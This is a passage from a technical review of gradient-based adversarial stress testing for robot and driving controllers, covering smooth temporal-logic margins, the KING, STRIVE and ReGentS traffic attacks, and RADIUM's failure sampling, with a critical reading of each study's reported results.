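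Fixed steps of 0.1 use only the sign of the gradient. Steps proportional to the gradient grow as the slope steepens. If α is chosen to make the first step 0.1, friction goes from 0.7 to 0.6, 0.46 and 0.24. A fourth step would take it to −0.64, which is physically impossible, so the projection would return it to the lower limit of 0.1. A good α is harder to find when φ mixes friction coefficients with wind speeds and distances. Most of the driving studies below use Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step using a running average of its recent gradients.

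Projection is easy when every parameter has its own upper and lower limit, because the search can clip each one separately. *Off the Rails* (2026) applies projected gradient steps to the camera images of driving planners and uses projection to keep the change to each image within a fixed limit. But no simple formula gives the nearest plausible traffic pattern, so searches over driving scenarios usually adjust each car's steering and acceleration and compute its path with a vehicle model. This keeps every path drivable, and penalties in J discourage other implausible behaviour, such as leaving the road.

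### Restarts

Gradient ascent follows the local slope, so the result depends on the starting point. The cautious controller from earlier, which approaches 1 m/s more slowly for every 0.1 drop in friction, collides only when μ is below about 0.15. Its final gap is widest, at about 11.4 m, when μ is 0.57. At μ = 0.7, J rises with friction, so a search that starts there moves up to the limit of μ = 1 and ends with the car still 9.5 m short of the obstacle.

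Any start below 0.57 leads to those collisions. If the tester draws starting points uniformly at random between 0.1 and 1, each has a 52% chance of leading to a collision, and the chance that at least one of five does is 97%. In driving studies, the starting points are usually different traffic scenes, so a restart changes the road layout as well as the parameter values.

### From a written rule to a margin

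A pass/fail flag has no slope to climb, so the search uses the negative of a margin as J and sets J* to zero.

Most pass/fail rules depend on continuous quantities. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), a simulated quadrotor has crashed if its height falls below 0.05 m, it tilts by more than 60°, or it strays more than 1 m from its intended position. A tester could measure the distance to each limit and have the adversary reduce the smallest. If the drone is 0.8 m up, tilted by 45° and 0.4 m off course, the distances are 0.75 m, 15° and 0.6 m. Ignoring units, the smallest is 0.6, so the adversary pushes the drone further off course. If the software measures angles in radians, 15° becomes 0.26, and the adversary tries to tip the drone over instead. Dividing each distance by its typical range removes the dependence on units, but the tester's choice of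 scale still influences which failure the search pursues.

An adversary can often reuse a training cost unchanged, because it maximises what training minimises. *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) trains a drone with a clearance cost that combines a quadratic barrier with a softplus penalty, log(1 + eˣ), and depends on how fast the drone approaches the obstacle. The softplus penalty rises steeply near an obstacle and is almost flat far away. That works for training a drone in a cluttered room, but it leaves an adversary little gradient to follow when the drone starts well clear of everything, unlike plain distance, which doesn't flatten out.

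A safety rule normally has to hold for the whole run, so the margin is the smallest value over all time steps. The gradient of an exact minimum passes through the closest moment alone, and it jumps whenever another moment becomes the closest. *GradSTL* (2025) therefore uses smooth versions of the minimum and maximum. A common replacement for the minimum of m values is

−(1/k) log Σᵢ exp(−k aᵢ)

This smooth minimum spreads the gradient over the values in proportion to exp(−k aᵢ). If the gaps at three moments are 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0 m and k is 2, their weights are 55%, 45% and 0.1%, so the search works on both near misses at once.

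The smooth minimum of those gaps is 1.70 m, although the cars never come closer than 2.0 m. The error can be as large as log(m)/k, which is 2.2 m for m = 80 time steps and k = 2, enough to turn a 2 m miss into an apparent collision. A larger k reduces the error but brings back the sudden switching. A search can safely use the smooth minimum for the gradient if it uses the exact minimum to decide whether the rollout failed.

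Signal temporal logic extends the idea to rules with several clauses. "And" and "always" become minimums, "or" and "eventually" become maximums, and "not" reverses the sign. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) explains that this logic suits gradient methods because it applies to real-valued signals, whereas the older linear temporal logic works on discrete states.

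For example, consider the levitating magnet from the ARCH-COMP competition. Between seconds 1 and 37, whenever the magnet is out of tolerance, it must return within 2 seconds and then stay in tolerance for 1 second. Let e(t) be the tolerance minus the magnet's distance from its target, so that e is positive when the magnet is close enough. The margin is

min over t of max{ e(t), max over s in [t, t+2] of min over r in [s, s+1] of e(r) }

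Suppose the target is 2, which makes the tolerance 0.065, and a sudden change of target leaves the magnet 0.3 away. Then e(t) is −0.235. If the magnet still gets as far as 0.1 from the target during the best one-second stretch that follows, that stretch scores −0.035. The larger value is −0.035, so the magnet breaks the rule by 0.035, and J is at least 0.035. The adversary can raise J by changing the target signal to make even the best stretch worse.

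*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) found no mature tool for calculating smooth scores of this kind. It used existing software to find the critical moment in each run and lowered the score there. Such tools now exist, and speed has become a concern. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) scores all time steps in parallel instead of one after another, which makes the scores and their gradients much faster to compute for long signals.

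### Recent comparisons with black-box search

One of the few recent direct comparisons on a learned controller also uses the magnet. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) treat the magnet and its neural-network controller as one unknown system. They run it one or more times with random inputs, train a neural network to predict the magnet's motion, and convert that network into an explicit formula. An optimiser then uses the formula's exact gradients to find a target signal predicted to break the rule, which they test on the original simulator. If the rule still holds, they add the new run to the training data and repeat the cycle, up to a limit of ten runs.

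The table shows how many of the ten trials succeeded and the mean number of simulator runs in the successful ones. The looser rule raises the relative tolerance from 3% to 4%, which makes it harder to violate. In the three-second pattern, the magnet has to overshoot to above 3.2 and then settle around 2, while the adversary can move the target only between 1.95 and 2.05.

| Search | Settling rule | Looser settling rule | Three-second pattern |
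|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients through a learned model (Kötz and colleagues) | 10, 3.0 runs | 10, 2.4 runs | 6, 4.8 runs |
| Linear learned model, no gradient ascent (FReaK) | 10, 2.0 runs | 10, 30.9 runs | 10, 192.3 runs |
| Learned model with black-box search (ARIsTEO) | 5, 133.4 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian optimisation (Moonlight) | 10, 26.8 runs | no result | 9, 142.7 runs |
| CMA-ES with tree search (ForeSee) | 10, 122.8 runs | 6, 963.7 runs | no result |
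| Uniform random | 10, 38.6 runs | no result | no result |

Kötz and colleagues took the other tools' figures from the 2024 competition instead of rerunning the tools. The table uses the part of the competition in which tools could choose the shape of the input signal, because the gradient method could too. With restricted inputs, random search succeeded in eight of ten trials on the three-second pattern.

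The gradient method has a large advantage on the looser rule. It found a violation in every trial, using two or three runs, and FReaK was the only other tool to succeed every time. On the three-second pattern, the gradient method failed in four trials, though each of those ended after ten runs, far fewer than the other tools used.

It is less clear how much of the saving comes from gradients. FReaK also learns a model of the system but searches it with a mixed-integer solver, and it needed only two runs on the ordinary settling rule. A good model may therefore be enough for an easy rule. On the looser rule, either the gradients or the more flexible model could explain the difference. The comparison counts only simulator runs, not the time spent training a new model in every cycle, so it matters most when simulator runs are slow.

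Evidence from outside stress testing also favors gradients for problems with many parameters. *Learned Differentiable Physics for Planning with and Designing Deformable-manipulation Tools* (2026) compares gradient descent with the cross-entropy method on a planning task, choosing 48 numbers that make four simulated grippers squeeze dough into a given shape. Gradient descent reduced the error from 4.97 mm to 1.35 mm, while the cross-entropy method reached 3.37 mm in the same time. The gradient search took as much computation as 78 rollouts, slightly more than one batch of 64 for the cross-entropy method. The learned simulator had produced the target shape itself, so a near-perfect answer was available and the gradients were exact for the task, whereas a stress test often has neither advantage.

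*Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) optimises the physical design of a system and trains a controller for each design. Gradients outperformed Bayesian optimisation and an evolution strategy, and the advantage grew with the number of design parameters. Gradients also improved designs on which the evolution strategy had already converged. A stress test keeps the controller's weights fixed, so the size of the advantage may not carry over, but its growth with the number of parameters matches the argument for computing gradients.

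Direct comparisons of gradient search and black-box search are scarcer for legged and flying robots. *Keep on Going* (2025) found that an adversary could disrupt humanoid walking controllers, including ones trained with randomised conditions. But the adversary is a learned policy, and it is compared with random disturbances, so the results don't show how the two search methods differ.

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) used gradients to attack SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two planners that work from camera images. They kept the renderer out of the search because rendering a single 5.4-second scene for the planners' six cameras takes about 1.4 GPU-hours. Instead, they copied the part of each planner that chooses a trajectory, froze its weights, and trained a small network to feed it the true positions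 of cars and lanes. Gradients pass through this surrogate to the steering and acceleration of one adversarial car.

Finding 50 scenes for one planner took about 30 GPU-hours. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a gradient-free search with the real planner would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours, but they did not run one. Their estimate corresponds to rendering about 60 candidates for each of 50 scenes. The estimated reduction in compute therefore comes from avoiding the renderer, which a black-box search on the same surrogate would also avoid.

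The experiment shows that attacks found through a surrogate can work on the original planner. In the rendered scenes, SparseDrive hit the adversarial car in 32 of 50 cases and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. A check had already removed the 15% of attacks that left no safe escape. Training on these scenes reduced the collision rate on NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop benchmark, from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. When DiffusionDrive trained on SparseDrive's scenes instead, its rate fell by only 6.7 points, so the attacks seem to exploit weaknesses specific to each planner. On ordinary driving data, though, the surrogates predicted only a little over half of their planners' collisions, which suggests that the search misses many failures.

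### KING

KING (2022) remains the clearest comparison of gradient and black-box search in traffic, because it ran both on the same scenarios with the same computing budget. Its main target was AIM-BEV, a neural network trained to imitate a rule-based driver that can read the simulator's internal data. AIM-BEV receives an accurate overhead map of the road and nearby vehicles and outputs four points for the car to drive through. Two simple controllers turn these points into steering and throttle commands.

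CARLA, the driving simulator for which AIM-BEV was trained, cannot return gradients, so Hanselmann and colleagues replaced its vehicle physics with the kinematic bicycle model. This model represents a car with one front and one rear wheel and computes its position, heading and speed from its steering and acceleration. A run lasts 20 seconds with four time steps per second. Each adversarial car has one steering value and one acceleration value per step, so one car has 160 parameters and four have 640.

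Hanselmann and colleagues minimise their cost. With the signs reversed, it becomes

J = −D + λ min(d, τ) − γR

D is the tested car's average distance, over the whole run, from the adversarial car with the smallest such average. Maximising J brings that adversary closer. The number d is the smallest distance between any two adversaries at any moment. The λ term keeps them apart, and the cap τ stops it from having any effect once they are at a safe distance. R grows when adversaries approach or enter off-road areas. λ and γ weight these two penalties.

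J only guides the search. A separate geometric check tests whether the cars' bounding boxes overlap. A scenario counts as a success if the tested car collides while every adversary stays on the road and no two adversaries collide.

The gradient in KING omits the indirect path, which is how the tested car's response would change if an adversary moved differently. The tested car still reacts in every rollout, but leaving its response out of the gradient saves the computation of differentiating through the neural network and the renderer.

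Hanselmann and colleagues chose 80 routes through junctions on four CARLA maps and ran each with one, two and four adversaries, for a total of 240 scenarios. Each search had 180 seconds on one GPU per scenario. The last two columns of the table show the average GPU-seconds a search took to find collisions in half of the scenarios.

| Search | 1 adversary | 2 adversaries | 4 adversaries | Overall | Time to 50%, 1 adversary | Time to 50%, 4 adversaries |
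|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 9.3 | 15.2 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Gradient, both paths | 81.3% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| KING (direct path only) | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% | 10.0 | 6.4 |

The 20% higher success rate reported in the abstract is a relative gain over CMA-ES, the best of the black-box methods. The gradient-based search found collisions in 198 of the 240 scenarios and CMA-ES in 164, a difference of 14 percentage points. That difference is too large to plausibly be luck, but random search also found collisions in 160 scenarios, so a tester didn't need gradients for most of them.

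KING was not always faster, either. With one adversary, random search reached the 50% mark slightly sooner, in 9.25 seconds against KING's 9.98, because each of its iterations takes less computation. With two, CMA-ES was slightly faster. KING's speed advantage appeared with four adversaries, where it took 6.4 seconds and random search took 15.2. This would be expected if a good search direction helps more in a space of 640 parameters than in one of 160, but going from two adversaries to four also makes it harder for the black-box methods to keep the cars on the road and away from each other.

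The evidence that dropping the indirect path improves the search is weaker. A preprint by Hanselmann and colleagues gave 75.8% for the gradient with both paths, but the published version gives 79.2%, only 3.3 points below KING. That difference is eight scenarios out of 240 and could easily be chance. With four adversaries, the gradient with both paths found one more collision than KING. The saving in computation is clearer, since an iteration took 1.9 seconds without the indirect path and 3.3 seconds with it. Hanselmann and colleagues suggest that the indirect path will become more important as controllers become more robust.

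Bandit-TD, which estimates gradients using finite differences, found collisions in only 29.6% of scenarios, less than half the rate of random search. Each iteration took 4.4 seconds, longer than computing the full gradient exactly.

KING can also attack controllers whose sensors are not differentiable. Hanselmann and colleagues ran it with four adversaries against TransFuser, which drives from CARLA's camera and laser-scanner data. About 80% of the scenarios ended in a collision. For both AIM-BEV and TransFuser, the rule-based expert found no safe path in around 20% of the scenarios. The expert knows the exact state of the traffic, so these cases are weak evidence of a fault in the controller. The remaining collisions were avoidable and included cut-ins, head-on crashes and side impacts at junctions.

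Hanselmann and colleagues then collected about 300 avoidable collisions, held out a fifth of them for testing, and trained AIM-BEV on how the expert handled the rest. The results were:

| Training data | Collisions in held-out KING scenarios | Collisions in hand-made junction tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 100% | 17.5% |
| More ordinary driving | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| KING scenarios only | 28.6% | 6.1% |
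| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% |

The first column overstates the method's benefit. The adversaries in the held-out scenarios follow fixed paths designed to hit the original AIM-BEV, so almost any change in its driving will avoid some of them. Training on more ordinary driving alone lowered the collision rate to 57.1%, and the further drop to 28.6% better measures what the KING scenarios contributed. The junction tests are more convincing because they were not designed around AIM-BEV's old behaviour, and collisions in them fell by more than half. Training on both ordinary driving and KING scenarios gave the best overall driving score, since the controller trained on KING scenarios alone completed less of its routes.

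### Keeping the traffic plausible

The bicycle model can produce paths that a car could follow but a driver would be unlikely to choose. Rempe, Philion and colleagues addressed this with a learned traffic model in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. Their method, STRIVE, represents each vehicle's future motion as a short list of numbers, which a neural network trained on recorded traffic decodes into a path. The search changes these numbers instead of the steering and acceleration, and its objective function penalises lists that the network estimates to be unlikely.

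The penalty needs an exception because the recorded traffic contains no collisions, so a strict penalty would prevent them. STRIVE calculates which vehicle is closest to hitting the tested car, using weights much like those of the smooth minimum, and relaxes the penalty for that vehicle. The rest of the traffic has to remain ordinary. Because STRIVE selects the adversary during the search, the tester doesn't have to choose one in advance.

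STRIVE treats the tested planner as a black box. In each iteration, it runs the planner, then adjusts the traffic model's prediction for the planner's car to match the path the planner took. Gradients flow through this prediction instead of the planner. For a rule-based planner, the predicted and actual paths ended up 1.23 m apart on average.

The rule-based planner collided in 1.2% of the scenarios before the search and 27.4% after it. STRIVE looked for a path that would have avoided each collision and found one in 86.8% of cases. These rates aren't comparable with KING's because the planners, starting scenes and tests for a safe path all differ. Rempe and colleagues also didn't run a black-box search.

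Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE's learned traffic model with a bicycle-model attack similar to earlier work, in which a single chosen adversary follows whatever acceleration profile the search finds. Among scenarios where both methods caused a collision, the bicycle-model adversary accelerated about twice as hard and left the road in 16.5% of cases, against 10.8% for STRIVE. STRIVE's collisions were also more often avoidable (83.5% against 73.4%). However, the tested car in this comparison replayed its recorded path and could not react. The bicycle-model attack had no differentiable stand-in for a reactive planner, so attacking one would have required finite differences, which the researchers found to be about 40 times slower, at several hours per scenario.

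More recent work often uses diffusion models, which generate traffic by gradually removing noise from random motion. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) steers such a model towards collisions with a black-box planner, and its adversary adapts to the tested car's actions at every time step. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reviews the field and names heavy computation as the main limitation of diffusion methods.

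*ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) kept KING's approach and corrected its most obvious mistakes. It moved the method to Waymax, a differentiable simulator that replays real traffic recorded by Waymo, with up to 32 vehicles in a scene. KING's success rate there was 49%, compared with around 80% in CARLA. Several features of KING's objective function misdirected the search.

The objective selects the adversary with the smallest average distance to the tested car, so the search can settle on a parked car when a car turning across the junction would be a much better candidate. Because the distance is averaged over the whole run, the search also moves a vehicle towards the tested car at moments irrelevant to a possible collision.

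The steering gradient can even turn an adversary the wrong way. Suppose the adversary is 20 m directly ahead of the tested car, both travel at 10 m/s, and the adversary's heading is 6° to the left. After one second they are 19.97 m apart. If the heading were 12° to the left, they would be 19.89 m apart, because the adversary would move forward less. The gradient update therefore turns the adversary further away, and each update strengthens the effect. The adversary swerves and may leave the road or hit another vehicle, although braking would have brought the cars together. Small offsets like this are common because headings in recorded traffic are slightly noisy.

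ReGentS cancels the steering update when an adversary spends enough of the run ahead of the tested car and pointing away from its path. It also excludes parked vehicles and those that remain in a 45° sector behind the tested car, since being hit from behind is often unavoidable. With these rules, the search caused collisions in 90 of the 149 scenarios that were previously free of them (60.4%), against 73 for the original method. The improvement is worthwhile, but its size is uncertain with so few scenarios. Yin and colleagues judged plausibility only by inspecting examples. They also did not test random or black-box search, so their experiment doesn't show whether KING's advantage over those methods holds in recorded traffic.

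## Using gradients to sample many different failures

Gradient ascent climbs to a local maximum that depends on where it starts, so each run returns at most one failure and may miss a much worse one nearby. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues give a two-parameter example in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026). The cost surface has two parallel ridges, one 200 high and the other 500, and the adversary maximizes the cost minus a penalty of three times the squared distance from its starting point. Ascent from (−1, 1) stops on the lower ridge, where the penalized cost is about 126. Ascent from (1, −1) stops on the higher ridge, at a point where the penalized cost would be about 415 even with the penalty measured from (−1, 1). The first run misses that point because the gradient at its start points towards the lower ridge.

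Restarting the search from many points finds more local maxima, but it doesn't show how likely the conditions around each one are. If one maximum attracts most of the starts, it will also dominate the results. Dawson and colleagues add that a controller retrained on such an unbalanced set of failures will overfit to them. Their method, RADIUM, samples scenarios from a probability distribution that favors failures and gives more weight to those more likely to occur.

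### The failure distribution

The obvious choice is the scenario distribution restricted to failures, which equals p(φ) where J(φ) ≥ J* and zero everywhere else (up to a constant). But it is zero for every safe scenario, so it gives a sampler no hint of where the failures are. RADIUM softens the edge:

p_failure(φ) ∝ p(φ) exp(−[J* − J(φ)]₊)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The sampler only compares two scenarios at a time, so the constant of proportionality is unnecessary. The bracket [x]₊ is the exponential linear unit, which equals x when x is positive and eˣ − 1 otherwise. A safe scenario that falls short of the threshold by 1 therefore has 37% of the weight of an equally probable borderline failure, and one that falls short by 5 has less than 1%. Beyond the threshold, extra severity soon stops adding much weight, and even the most severe failure has at most e ≈ 2.7 times the weight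 of an equally probable borderline one.

For the braking car, about 68% of the samples from this distribution would be collisions, compared with 0.23% of ordinary drives. The most common friction would be about 0.40, just below the critical value of 0.417. The rest of the samples would be near misses. Their share depends on the units of J, because measuring the gap in centimetres would multiply every shortfall by 100 and leave almost no near misses.

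The levelling-off helps keep the samples from crowding around the most severe failures. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023), the conference version of this work, used p(φ)e^J(φ), which rewards severity without limit. On the braking car, that formula would put practically all the samples at the lowest friction allowed. If that limit is 0.1, the samples would describe the same once-in-a-billion road that plain ascent finds.

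### Tempering

A sampler that moves in small steps can get stuck near one kind of failure. Suppose two kinds of failure are separated by safe scenarios that all fall short of the failure threshold by 10. Each of those scenarios has e⁻¹⁰, or about 1/22,000, of the weight of a borderline failure, so the sampler will hardly ever cross from one kind to the other.

Tempering lowers this barrier at the start of the search. RADIUM multiplies the bracket by a number τ that rises from 0 towards 1:

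p_τ(φ) ∝ p(φ) exp(−τ[J* − J(φ)]₊)

At τ = 0, this is the scenario distribution, which is easy to sample. At τ = 0.1, the safe scenarios between the two kinds of failure have 37% of the weight of a borderline failure, so samples can reach both kinds before a higher τ makes the scenarios between them harder to cross. For the braking car, the most common friction value falls from 0.70 at τ = 0 to about 0.65 at τ = 0.2 and 0.40 at τ = 1.

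In round i of N, RADIUM sets τ = 1 − exp(−αi/N). With α = 5, the value in its tasks without cameras, τ reaches 0.39 after a tenth of the rounds and 0.92 halfway through, so the samples have only a short time to spread out. Running several chains in parallel from different starting points also helps them spread out, and Dawson and Fan found that tempering was not always necessary.

### One step of the Langevin sampler

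RADIUM can use several samplers. Its gradient-based experiments use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, or MALA, which combines a gradient step with random noise and a test that accepts or rejects the result. One step from the present scenario φ goes as follows:

1. Compute the drift g(φ), the gradient of log p_τ(φ). It equals ∇log p(φ) + τs∇J(φ), where s is 1 for a safe rollout and e^(J* − J) for a failure.
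2. Propose a new scenario, φ′ = φ + δg(φ) + η. Here δ is the step size and η is Gaussian noise with variance 2δ in each parameter.
3. Run a rollout at φ′ and compute its cost and gradient.
4. Calculate the acceptance ratio,
   r = [p_τ(φ′) q(φ | φ′)] / [p_τ(φ) q(φ′ | φ)],
   where q(b | a) = exp(−|b − a − δg(a)|²/4δ) measures how readily the sampler proposes b from a.
5. Move to φ′ with probability min(1, r). Otherwise stay at φ and count it as a sample again.

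The drift has two parts that usually conflict. In the braking example at μ = 0.5 and τ = 1, the scenario distribution pulls the friction up towards 0.7 with a gradient of 20, while the cost pulls it down with a gradient of 45.9. With δ = 0.0005, the net drift of −25.9 lowers the friction by 0.013, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.032. Once the car collides, s shrinks and the cost's pull weakens, so the sampler stays among the more likely failures instead of moving to the most extreme ones.

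Suppose the noise in this step is −0.02. The proposal is then μ = 0.467, which has 2.47 times the weight of 0.5. The reverse move, from 0.467 back to 0.5, is 0.39 times as likely to be proposed as the forward move, because the drift works against it. The product of the two ratios is 0.97, so the sampler accepts the proposal 97% of the time. If step 4 compared only the weights, the drift would make the chain visit the high-weight region too often.

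If g is zero everywhere, the proposal is pure noise. The distance from φ to φ′ is the same in both directions, so the two q terms cancel and the acceptance ratio becomes p_τ(φ′)/p_τ(φ). This is ordinary random-walk Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which needs only the costs, and RADIUM uses it as its gradient-free variant. (A zero gradient of J alone is not enough, because the scenario distribution would still pull φ towards typical conditions.) Both samplers have the same target distribution, but the gradient can change how many rollouts they take to reach it.

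### The convergence theorem

Dawson and colleagues prove a bound on that number for MALA, building on a general result about sampling. They assume that the gradient of J changes by at most L per unit of distance. The logarithm of the scenario distribution must also be smooth, and outside some finite region it must curve downwards at a rate of at least m. If m > L and the step size is suitable, the chain comes within a tolerance ε of the target distribution in on the order of

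d² ln(1/ε)

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters, and ε bounds the difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to any event. Going from 10 parameters to 100 therefore multiplies the bound by about 100. The condition m > L ensures that, far from ordinary conditions, scenarios become improbable faster than the cost can make them attractive.

This condition is strict. The braking example is smooth and has only one parameter, and MALA should have no trouble with it, but it doesn't meet the condition. A standard deviation of 0.1 in friction gives m = 100, while the slope of J changes at a rate of 67 at μ = 0.7, more than 300 at the critical friction and about 23,000 at μ = 0.1.

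Rigid contact violates the smoothness assumption, as Dawson and colleagues acknowledge, because the force on a foot or gripper can jump when it touches something. They also say the assumption is hard to verify in practice. In their camera-based tasks, they blur the scene and round off its geometry to make J smoother.

Dawson and Fan conclude from the conference version of the theorem that gradient sampling finds more accurate failures than gradient-free methods with the same number of samples. That doesn't follow, because the theorem limits how slow MALA can be but not how fast a random walk can be. The case for gradients therefore depends on experiments.

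### RADIUM's experiments

The conference paper tested whether the predicted failures covered the dangerous part of the scenario distribution. In each task, each method produced an improved design and a set of predicted failures for it. Dawson and Fan compared the costs of those failures with the costs of 100,000 random scenarios. For drone formations and power grids, the final designs from plain gradient search and from training on random scenarios handled every predicted failure but still had high costs in many of the random scenarios. Only the sampling methods predicted the worst cases accurately, and they did so both with and without gradients, so the better coverage came from sampling.

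The 2024 extension covers 12 environments, six of them with cameras. The table shows the number of scenario parameters in each task and how many times longer a rollout took with differentiation than without it.

| Task | Scenario parameters | Number | Rollout time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots searching for hiders (2 sizes) | Hiders' paths | 100 or 200 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Drone formation (2 sizes) | Wind field | 1,280 | 1.1–1.7 |
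| Power grid (2 sizes) | Properties of transmission lines | 20 or 80 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Car overtaking on a highway, camera | Other cars' actions | 20 | 2.5 |
| Car at an intersection, camera | Other cars' actions | 30 | 3.0 |
| Drone among obstacles, camera (2 versions) | Wind and obstacle positions | 12 | 4.5–4.7 |
| Robot grasping a box or a mug, camera | Object positions | 4 | 1.1 |

Dawson and colleagues compared both variants of RADIUM with three baselines. The first, "Learning to collide", is a black-box search based on reinforcement learning. The second alternates between gradient attacks and gradient repairs of the controller. The third uses gradients to train the controller on a fixed set of random scenarios, without searching for failures. In the camera tasks, the original controller replaced this third baseline because it had already been trained on varied conditions or by imitation.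 Each method had the same total number of samples, and each experiment ran with four random seeds.

The main scores are the failure rate and the costs over 1,000 new scenarios drawn from p(φ). On the tasks without cameras, all the gradient methods beat both gradient-free methods, and RADIUM with gradients did best. Its solutions had costs up to ten times lower than those of gradient-free solutions, and it converged in as few as half the iterations.

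These scores measure the repaired system, though, and RADIUM uses gradients to repair it as well as to attack it. The baseline with fixed random scenarios never searched for failures, yet it beat both of the gradient-free methods that did. Its advantage must have come from the repair, and the same may be true of much of RADIUM's. None of the six tasks without cameras involves a learned controller. In these tasks, the repair changes planned paths or generator settings, which consist of 30 to 120 numbers in all.

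The camera tasks do involve neural networks, with 64,000 to 266,000 weights. On these tasks, the plain gradient attack did no better than black-box search. Dawson and colleagues suspect the cause is the renderer, whose gradients can vary wildly where one object hides another. Both variants of RADIUM had low failure rates, and the gradient variant was better on some tasks. The researchers credit the accept/reject step, which can reject a huge jump caused by a bad gradient. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by running the sampler without that step.

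Giving each method the same number of samples also favours gradients somewhat, because it doesn't account for computing time. In the drone task, a gradient-free search could run more than four times as many rollouts in the same time. Differentiation slowed the search most in some of the tasks where it helped least.

### The trial on a model car

Dawson and colleagues also tested a one-tenth-scale car that has to overtake others. Its controller combines a planned path, a rule for avoiding rear-end collisions and a neural network that steers and accelerates using depth images. RADIUM found a scenario that made the car crash in simulation, and the real car crashed in it too. After the repair, the car did not crash in the new worst case RADIUM found for it.

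They then tested both controllers on random scenarios:

| Controller | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% of 1,000 | 25% of 20 |
| Repaired | 0.6% of 1,000 | 5% of 20 |

Dawson and colleagues describe this as a fivefold improvement on hardware, from five failures in 20 trials to one in 20. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The improvement in simulation is much more certain. The original controller failed almost six times as often on the real car as in simulation, a gap too large to attribute to chance, so the simulated failure rate seems to have been too low.

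### Learning a whole distribution of adversarial conditions

A sampler has to run many rollouts for each new set of failures. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues instead train a neural network T that turns ordinary physical parameters directly into adversarial ones. Feeding it many ordinary scenarios produces a whole adversarial distribution. The network learns to maximise the average of

J(T(φ)) − λ|T(φ) − φ|²

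where λ sets the penalty for moving far from ordinary conditions.

Because of the penalty, an optimal adversary pairs starting points with destinations so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. Separate gradient searches don't ensure this. In the example with two ridges, they move their starting points by a total squared distance of 36.6. Exchanging the destinations would reduce this to 28.0 and still produce the same two adversarial scenarios. To guarantee that no such exchange can reduce the total, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues make T the gradient of a convex function, which they represent with an input-convex neural network.

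They test the idea on cart-pole, a standard task in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The scenario parameters are the pole's mass and half-length. The cost J is the negative of the number of steps before the pole falls or the cart goes out of bounds, up to 1,000. To train T, they differentiate through the simulated motion and the controller's reactions, so the gradient includes both the direct and the indirect path. Three parts of the calculation would block it:

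- The controller chooses left or right, and a small change in its inputs usually doesn't change the choice. The forward simulation keeps the hard choice, but the backward pass treats the force as a smooth average of the two pushes, weighted by the controller's preferences. This trick is called a straight-through estimator.
- An episode ends abruptly when the pole or cart crosses a limit. A smooth survival score, which falls as either approaches its limit, replaces this rule. The scores multiply from step to step, and the sum of the products stands in for the length of the episode.
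- Clipping T's output to the allowed range would remove the gradient whenever the output fell outside it. A sigmoid function squeezes the output into the range instead.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that the first two changes generally bias the gradient. The bias from the survival score could be large. If the pole's limit is the 12° common in this task, a perfectly upright pole gets a survival score of about 0.985 per step under their settings. Over 1,000 perfect steps, the smoothed episode length is only about 66, and events after the first few hundred steps barely affect the gradient.

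Even so, training against the learned adversary worked well. The table shows the mean number of steps each retrained controller lasted with λ = 1. The last three columns use conditions outside the training range.

| Adversary during training | Ordinary pole | Heavy pole | Short pole | Strong gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 179 | 156 | 158 |
| Separate gradient ascent | 342 | 279 | 236 | 238 |
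| Unconstrained network | 228 | 215 | 193 | 193 |
| Gradient ascent with shared results | 570 | 426 | 342 | 340 |
| Input-convex network | 829 | 725 | 562 | 473 |

The convexity constraint seems essential, because an unconstrained network did worse than separate ascent. The input-convex network also came first in every test at two other values of λ. The reported error margins cover 1,000 rollouts of each trained controller, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. That variation may be large, since separate ascent on the ordinary pole scored 383, 255 and 342 at λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

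As with RADIUM, these scores are for a retrained controller, so the experiment doesn't measure how many failures T finds in a fixed one. The controller trained without an adversary was weak, and the gains on the ordinary pole are about as large as those under harder conditions, so the adversary improved training in general as well as robustness.

The learned distribution may not be varied, either. It is meant to raise the average cost, and several ordinary scenarios can end up at nearly the same failure. "Gradient ascent with shared results" explicitly lets every starting point switch to the best destination any of them has found. In the example with two ridges, both starting points would end up on the higher one. This makes the adversary stronger, but a tester who wanted both kinds of failure would miss one.

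### Other samplers that follow gradients

Stein variational gradient descent, or SVGD, builds variety into the search by moving a group of N points, called particles, together. The direction for particle i is

vᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ [k(xⱼ, xᵢ)∇log p(xⱼ) + β∇k(xⱼ, xᵢ)]

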